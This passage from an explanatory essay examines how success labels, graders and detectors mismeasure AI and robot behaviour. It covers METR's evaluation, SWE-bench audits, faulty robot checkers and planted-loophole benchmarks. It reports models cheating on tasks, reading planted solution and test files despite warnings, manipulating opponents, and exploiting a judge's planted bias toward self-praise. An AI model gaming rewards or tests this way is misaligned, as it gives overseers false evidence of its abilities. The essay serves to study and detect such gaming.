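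Counting cheating as failure understates what the model can do if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for copying an answer. Discarding the attempts is sound only if the tasks the model cheats on are no harder than the rest, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and the interval for the middle one spans a factor of almost 900. The lowest depends on how well METR detected cheating, because any it missed would count as success. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

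METR instead judged the model's ability from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

Some of the attempts METR examined passed when they should have failed, but tests can also fail correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change succeeds. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six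 experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they found.

At least 82 of the 138 audited problems (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests checked for details the description didn't require. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one of these, the description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

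The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Auditing hard problems is good for finding tests that reject correct work, but it is poorly suited to finding lax tests, which accept incorrect work. If a model passes a lax test with a wrong fix in all 64 runs, the problem looks solved and is left out of the audit.

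If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 passed 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the project had added this parameter in a later version. A model can pass such problems by drawing on a memorized copy of the published solution, but is likely to fail if it works from the description alone.

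OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI, describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and the flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

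The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. The engineers judged only 65.9% of the tasks sound, but models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so at least 14 percentage points of that score must come from tasks the engineers considered broken.

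*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### Robot success checkers that err both ways

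A robot simulator's success condition can also fail to match the instruction. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* used language models to audit 142 tasks in three benchmarks. One model reads the instruction and the success checker's code, lists what each requires, and proposes up to four situations in which the two might give different results. It then writes a program that creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original checker. A second model, which never sees the code, looks at images from several cameras and decides whether the checker was wrong.

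The first model proposed 568 situations, and the checker gave the predicted verdict in 183. After the second model's review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained across 49 tasks. Forty let a failed attempt pass. In one case, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it. The other 21 cause a valid attempt to be rejected, such as when the robot places a digit 8 upside down, even though it looks the same. Two human annotators confirmed all 61. The audit covers only situations that the first model proposed, so the true number of defects may be higher.

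The researchers then repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes with both versions. These are five of the 15 policies in their main comparison.

| Benchmark and policy | Success, original | Success, repaired | Passes overturned | Failures overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| RoboCasa365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 12.5% | 2.2% |
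| RoboDojo, Rex-M1 | 35.5% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| RoboDojo, VPP | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

The RoboTwin results cover all 50 tasks. The other two benchmarks include only tasks with a known defect, so their error rates are higher than they would be over the whole benchmark. The share of genuine successes that the original checker missed is a different figure from the one in the last column. VPP succeeded in 43 of 110 episodes according to the repaired checker, and the original checker had marked 10 of those 43, or 23%, as failures. For π0.5 on RoboTwin, the share is about 2%.

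The policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but results on individual tasks changed substantially. In a bell-pressing task, the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm. With a checker that requires real contact, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% and π0.5's fell to zero, while LingBot-VA's was unchanged. In another task, Evo-1 put a stapler on its mat in most episodes, but the original checker counted none of these as successes because it required an exact angle not specified in the instruction.

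A robot that stops above the bell may have missed it rather than gamed the checker, because policies of this kind learn largely by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on the same checker would be riskier, because the checker would give the full reward for stopping short. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty graders in reinforcement learning, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the policy can find the error and repeat it. Performance stalls or collapses when a policy can exploit wrong passes, while random errors mostly slow learning. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

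Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) became suspicious when some robot policies that had been sped up by approximating their calculations scored higher than the originals on some tasks. In *Faster and Better?*, they report 22 bugs and 4 design limitations in seven benchmarks. One task requires the robot to pick up a bottle and drop it in a bin. A sped-up policy knocked the bottle off the table, and the checker recorded a success because the bottle rolled into the target region. When the researchers also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before the bottle fell, that policy's success rate dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.

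The largest correction was on one group of tasks, where the faults had hidden almost all the successes of every policy. All four policies scored between 0.4% and 0.6% before the correction and between 52.2% and 53.2% after it. The original policy rose from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved from last place to first, but the change in rank means little because the four scores were so close both times.

Agents that plan with language models also have episodes wrongly labeled as failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) analyzes 413 failed episodes from one strong agent. Of these, 79 failed because of a success criterion that the instruction didn't state and 19 because of a condition that contradicted the instruction, together 24% of the failures.

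### When the simulator spoils a success

A success label can correctly describe the final state and still be a poor measure of the policy. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. The policy, LingBot-VA, places a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall and pushes the two apart in a single step. The can flies out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark records a failure. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the policy's 44 failures included such an ejection.

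An ejection doesn't prove that the policy would otherwise have succeeded, so Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of scoring the suspect episodes. The reported success rate on the five tasks was 83.1%. Replaying the recorded actions with a limit on the ejection speed gave 87.3%, and discarding the suspect episodes gave 98.0%. The range is wide for the same reason as in METR's evaluation. Discarding the suspect episodes gives the highest rate here because most of them were failures.

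In a simulator, a better solution is to correct the physics and rerun the policy. With a smaller threshold in the engine's collision detection, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and the ejections disappeared. The equivalent for METR would be to close each loophole and give GPT-5.6 Sol the same tasks again.

### Why most alarms can be false

When gaming is rare, even a small error rate in the label can inflate the estimated gaming rate. Suppose 100 episodes pass the proxy, and the agent gamed the reward in 2 of them and did the task in the other 98. The label correctly fails both gamed episodes, but it also fails 5% of the genuine successes, or about 5 episodes. The evaluator finds about 7 episodes with a high proxy reward and a failed label, of which about 5 are false alarms. An evaluator who counted all 7 as gaming would report a rate of 7% instead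 of 2%.

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because genuine successes are much more common than gamed episodes. If the agent had gamed 20 of the 100 episodes, the same label would produce 20 real alarms and 4 false ones. The assumed error rate of 5% lies between the 2% and 23% calculated above for π0.5 and VPP.

An evaluator who knows the label's error rates can correct the estimate:

gaming rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

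The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine successes that the label marks as failures, and the detection rate is the share of gamed episodes that it marks as failures. In the example, the correction gives (0.069 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct answer. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the evaluator assumed 3%, the estimate would be 4%, and if the evaluator assumed 7%, it would be slightly below zero.

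It helps to compare the trained policy with a base policy that never games, because the label raises false alarms for both. The alarm rate would be 6.9% for the trained policy and 5% for the base policy. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 2,400 passing episodes from each policy. The comparison also assumes that the label is wrong equally often for both policies, and the stapler and bell tasks show that this can be far from true.

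False alarms also do harm during operation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a study of monitors that reset a robot when they predict failure. Even with a detector that caught every failure instantly, the unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit once the false alarm rate passed 2% to 3%. A real monitor with a false alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than never intervening.

### Repairing the label

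The most direct fix is to have people review the episodes where the proxy and the label disagree, which in the example means watching 7 episodes instead of 100. The reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see anyone else's. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI had the engineers judge each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. They consider human verdicts the closest to the intended task, but note that these are expensive and can be subjective or inconsistent.

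Reviewing episodes where the proxy reward and the success label disagree removes false alarms, but it doesn't find gamed episodes that were labeled as successes. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the episodes where the two agree.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of episodes that people have to watch. Suppose two checks each fail 5% of genuine successes, independently of each other, and the evaluator raises an alarm only when both fail. The 98 genuine successes then produce about 0.2 false alarms instead of 4.9. However, more gaming goes undetected, because if each check independently catches 90% of it, both will catch only 81%. The reduction in false alarms disappears if the checks share a fault, such as the unstated rule about the stapler's angle.

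Repairing the checker itself deals with the cause. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* made three kinds of change:

- Some checkers had treated an object as released as soon as the gripper received the command to open. The repaired ones measure whether the fingers still press on the object.
- The researchers added conditions that the instruction requires and removed those it doesn't.
- The conditions must hold for one second, so a stack of blocks no longer counts while it is toppling.

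The repaired checkers still accepted 1,233 episodes by the benchmarks' scripted experts, which is evidence that the new rules weren't too strict. The researchers also kept the situations that had exposed the 61 defects, so they could test every later version of the code on them.

An evaluation with a stricter success label can still be biased in other ways. *SkillWeaver* (2026) counts an episode as a success only if the gripper lets go of the object, because the simulator's original condition also accepts episodes in which it never does. But the paper evaluates each checkpoint several times and reports the best run, which biases the score upwards. Some of its tasks have only 24 episodes, so one lucky episode adds about 4 percentage points.

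As with Eureka's reward search, evaluators also need a held-out label, one that nobody has used for training or choosing between policies. *Checking the Checkers* reports that learned graders become less accurate as the policy changes, so a check that was reliable for the starting policy may not be for the final one. The evaluator therefore has to measure the held-out label's errors again on episodes from the final policy.

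For language models, a held-out label must also stay out of the training data. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a repaired benchmark, keeping 500 of 1,699 problems after three expert engineers had reviewed each one. The review still missed at least 82 faulty problems, and by 2026 every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the published solutions or problem details from memory. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it says this takes far more work.

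## Detecting gaming when no success label is available

A reliable success label can take experts a lot of work to produce, and some tasks have none. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence of gaming, such as how an agent's actions differ from a trusted policy's, how small changes to the test affect its score, or whether it uses a loophole that the evaluator planted. Most of these methods still need a ground-truth score, either as an input or to test whether they work.

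### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues set up a detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable but not optimal, and a second policy of unknown quality. The detector must classify the second policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing that policy's true reward.

Their detectors compare the unknown policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. As the unknown policy runs in the simulator, the detector regularly computes how likely each policy is to take each action in the current state, then measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. One measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 (with base-2 logarithms) if the policies never take the same action. If the trusted policy accelerates 90% of the time and waits 10%, and the unknown policy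 does the reverse, the divergence is 0.53. The detector averages these values over the run and flags the policy as suspicious if the average is high.

Pan and colleagues graded the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gets 50%. The Hellinger distance in the table is another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

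| Simulator and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed near the merge only | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, average speed | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
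| Epidemic, no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. In the epidemic simulator, the mean Jensen–Shannon detector did worse than guessing, while the one based on the range of the Hellinger distance did very well. An evaluator without true rewards would not know which detector to trust.

The numbers are also rough. The first task has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which make 21 pairs, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. If the detector had scored one acceptable policy differently, the result could have changed by up to 33 percentage points.

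Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which combines precision P (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall R (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags). On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824 at their best threshold. Flagging every policy would give the same score, because precision would be 0.7 and recall would be 1.

The basic weakness of these detectors is that they measure how much a policy's actions differ from the trusted policy's, not whether the difference is harmful. They can flag a policy that merges more smoothly than the trusted one. Small differences in action can also add up to a large harm, as they did in the insulin simulator.

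Polynomaly also depended on true rewards, which the researchers needed to label the policies. They left out ambiguous policies, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. They warn that a detector used during training would have to withstand an agent that is learning to evade it.

### Six detectors, two of which use the true reward

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) judged single episodes instead of whole policies. They collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and gridworlds, using five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of these episodes and found gaming in 21.3% of them.

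On the expert-labelled episodes, a combination of six detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, catching about 375 of 459 gamed episodes and raising about 103 false alarms. If only 2% of episodes involved gaming, nearly four in five alarms would be false at the same error rates.

These figures don't show how well detection works without a ground-truth score, because two of the six detectors take the true reward as input. One compares the ratio of proxy to true reward with its usual value, and the other looks for a drop in the correlation between the two. The remaining four look for odd patterns in the reward, unusual sequences of actions, scores outside the normal range, and interference with the program that computes the reward.

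Removing either of the two detectors that use the true reward lowered the F1 score from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowered it by at most 0.013. The researchers removed only one detector at a time, so the test doesn't show how the other four would perform without both of these.

As a comparison method in the same study, Shihab and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct episodes that the experts had judged free of gaming, then flagged any episode that it reconstructed badly. Its precision was 72.4% and its recall 67.1%, which give a better idea of what is possible without the true reward. The method doesn't need the true reward for a new episode, but it first needs a set of episodes already judged free of gaming.

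The detectors themselves labeled the other 13,091 episodes, counting an episode as gamed if at least three of the six flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and use those episodes only to explore patterns. The evidence for the detectors' accuracy therefore comes from 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes.

### Stress-testing the score

The same researchers later rewrote the study as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026). The new version is based on a different idea, that a real improvement should survive a change that doesn't affect the task. If a simulated robot's high reward disappears when the physics changes slightly, the robot was probably exploiting a bug.

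This could expose the walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. It is less likely to expose the arm that hovers beside a block, because the arm receives reward for hovering regardless of the table's friction.

On 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes, the newer version of the paper reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for the stress test, the same figures the earlier version reported for its six detectors. One table in the newer version still lists six detectors for reinforcement learning. The figures therefore can't show what the stress test adds for simulated agents.

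The new experiments are on language models trained to please a judge, which is another language model that scores their answers. The researchers change an answer's format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and record how far the judge's score drops (Δ_format). They then alter the content while keeping the format, and record that drop too (Δ_content). The test statistic is

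G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer is suspicious if G is above 0.6.

In the paper's example of an honest answer, changing the format lowers the judge's score by 0.08 and changing the content lowers it by 0.15, so G is 0.35. In its example of gaming, the judge gave 8.2 out of 10 and people gave 5.1. Changing the format lowered the judge's score by 0.31, but changing the content raised it by 0.12, so G is about 1.6. The paper states that G lies between 0 and 1, which is true only if neither drop is negative. Its theoretical guarantee has the same problem, because a negative Δ_content makes the guaranteed gap between the judge's score and the true score negative.

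Three human raters labelled 1,200 pairs of answers to evaluate the stress test combined with two other detectors. The paper reports an overall precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6%, but these figures are for the best of its eight combinations of task and judge. The averages over all eight are about 72% and 76%.

Another test separated gaming that depends on format from gaming that persists after reformatting. The table shows the share of cases that each method detected. The correlation tracker raises an alarm when the judge's scores stop agreeing with human ratings.

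| Kind of gaming | Stress test | Correlation tracker | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test detected format-dependent exploits better than the comparison with human ratings did. It missed more than 80% of other exploits because reformatting leaves content such as an invented citation in the answer. The correlation tracker caught most of those, but it is a form of paired scoring because it needs human ratings of the same answers.

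If human ratings are too expensive, other models can replace them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trains a model against one judge and evaluates it with a panel of three judges from other model families. A panel is less likely to share the training judge's particular weaknesses, but it can't correct a mistake they all make.

### Planting loopholes in games

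Evaluators can also label the exploit instead of the outcome. They build a loophole into the environment and record whether the agent uses it, so they don't have to interpret strange episodes afterwards.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simulated file system alongside each of 21 text games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and Battleship, and planted up to two of four loopholes. They tested 12 models in runs of three games, with memory of earlier games in the run.

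| Loophole | What triggers the flag | Games | Average share of runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | Opening it | 13 | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Exploiting it | 5 | 34.8% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | Opening it | 8 | 17.5% |
| File that adds text to the opponent's input | Writing to it | 8 | 3.8% |

The rate averaged 17.2% across the four loopholes and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one loophole poorly predicted its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tried to manipulate the opponent in only 5.7%.

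Minesweeper has the highest average hacking rate, but that rate is also the hardest to interpret because a player might trigger the planted bug by accident. The bug reveals the mines if a player selects a square that is already open. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may trigger a bug accidentally, and that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. They still think many of the hacks were deliberate, because some models stated the rule in their reasoning before breaking it. Also, in a separate test with ten games of Wordle per run, a model that had opened the solution once almost always did so again.

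### Planting loopholes in coding tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands on a computer. It added a folder called "admin" containing the reference solution and the grading tests. File watchers recorded every time the agent read or changed those files. Five agents attempted every task under five sets of instructions, and the table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

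| Model | No warning | Told to avoid possible hacks | Told of a possible leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

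For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and more specific warnings reduced it to almost zero. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a higher rate with the general warning than without it, but with fewer than 90 runs in each condition, that increase could be due to chance. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because a designer who knew about a loophole would normally close it.

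The results from runs without a warning are harder to count as gaming. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents shouldn't explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full reference solution. It said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. The watchers flagged this run the same way as one where an agent copies the solution and doesn't report it.

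Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking, because the watchers can't detect an agent that exploits some other flaw. The rates are a lower bound only if every access to the planted files counts as hacking. Under a stricter definition, such as copying the answer after a clear prohibition, the true rate could be lower than the reported one.

### Planting a bias in the judge

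These two benchmarks test models that have finished training, so they measure what the essay on terminology calls task gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant the flaw in the training reward. Their system, CHERRL, uses one language model to score an answer's quality and another to check whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is

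biased score = clean score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. In six of the eight runs, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, blessings on the instruction tasks and layout on the health tasks, the model never began to exploit the bias.

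Because the researchers know what they planted, they can identify when the exploitation starts. They track the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. The onset is the first training step at which both measures pass their thresholds. They repeat the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds and use the most common result.

The dates also allow a fair test of detectors that have no access to clean scores. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads only the training logs, which contain the prompts, answers, biased scores and grading rules. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and then narrows down when the change happened.

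| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 383 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 |

The agent found all six. Its only large error was for layout, where the onset itself varied from step 301 to 443 depending on the thresholds. Two simpler monitors, which examined training steps in isolation, each missed three of the six. This is good evidence that gaming can be found in training logs without a success label. However, each run had a single bias, and most of the features are easy to notice once they become common. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained gaming.

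The onset labels the exploit, not a bad outcome. With α at 0.5, the gap between the scores is always half the share of answers that have the feature, so it is 0.2 if 40% of answers contain a blessing. Neither that gap nor the share of high-scoring answers shows whether the answers got worse, since an answer can include a blessing and still give sound medical advice.

The clean score also comes from a language model, so the researchers tested the trained models on separate benchmarks as well to check whether quality suffered. On an instruction-following benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 23.7 after training with the bias towards self-praise.

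### Outcome labels and exploit labels

A success label and a record of a planted exploit can disagree in both directions.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the planted loophole** | The agent opens the solution file, then writes its own working code | The agent opens the solution file and still gets the task wrong |
| **Did not use it** | The agent does the task properly, or succeeds through another flaw | The agent lacks the skill, or games the reward through another flaw |

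The success label is the better guide if the designer cares only about the result. For a robot that has to push a block to a target, the position of the block may be all that matters. The exploit label is better if the designer also cares how the agent achieved the result. In Wordle, a player can read the answer and enter it, and a label based on the final board would count this as an ordinary win. A success label can also cover such cases if it counts cheating as failure, as METR's does.

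An evaluator who has both labels can overstate a model's skill by counting successes only among hack-free attempts. Roth and colleagues measure skill by the win rate in games without a detected hack, which averaged 52.1%. But they found that most models hack more as a game gets harder, so the remaining games are probably easier than average. Suppose a model plays five easy games and five hard ones. It wins the easy games honestly, hacks four of the hard ones and loses the fifth. Its hack-free win rate is 5 out of 6, or 83%, although it won only half of the ten games honestly. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability had the same problem when METR discarded the cheating attempts.

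How often agents use a planted loophole also depends on the loophole. Roth and colleagues found that models hacked the games less when the planted files were harder to find. The Terminal Bench study also tested four of its five models on two existing benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. ImpossibleBench has tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of its tasks, but none cheated on more than 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

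Natural flaws may differ from planted ones, because designers plant loopholes they have already thought of. A team could plant a solution file in every task, watch it closely, and still miss an agent that steers a boat in circles in a lagoon to collect points.
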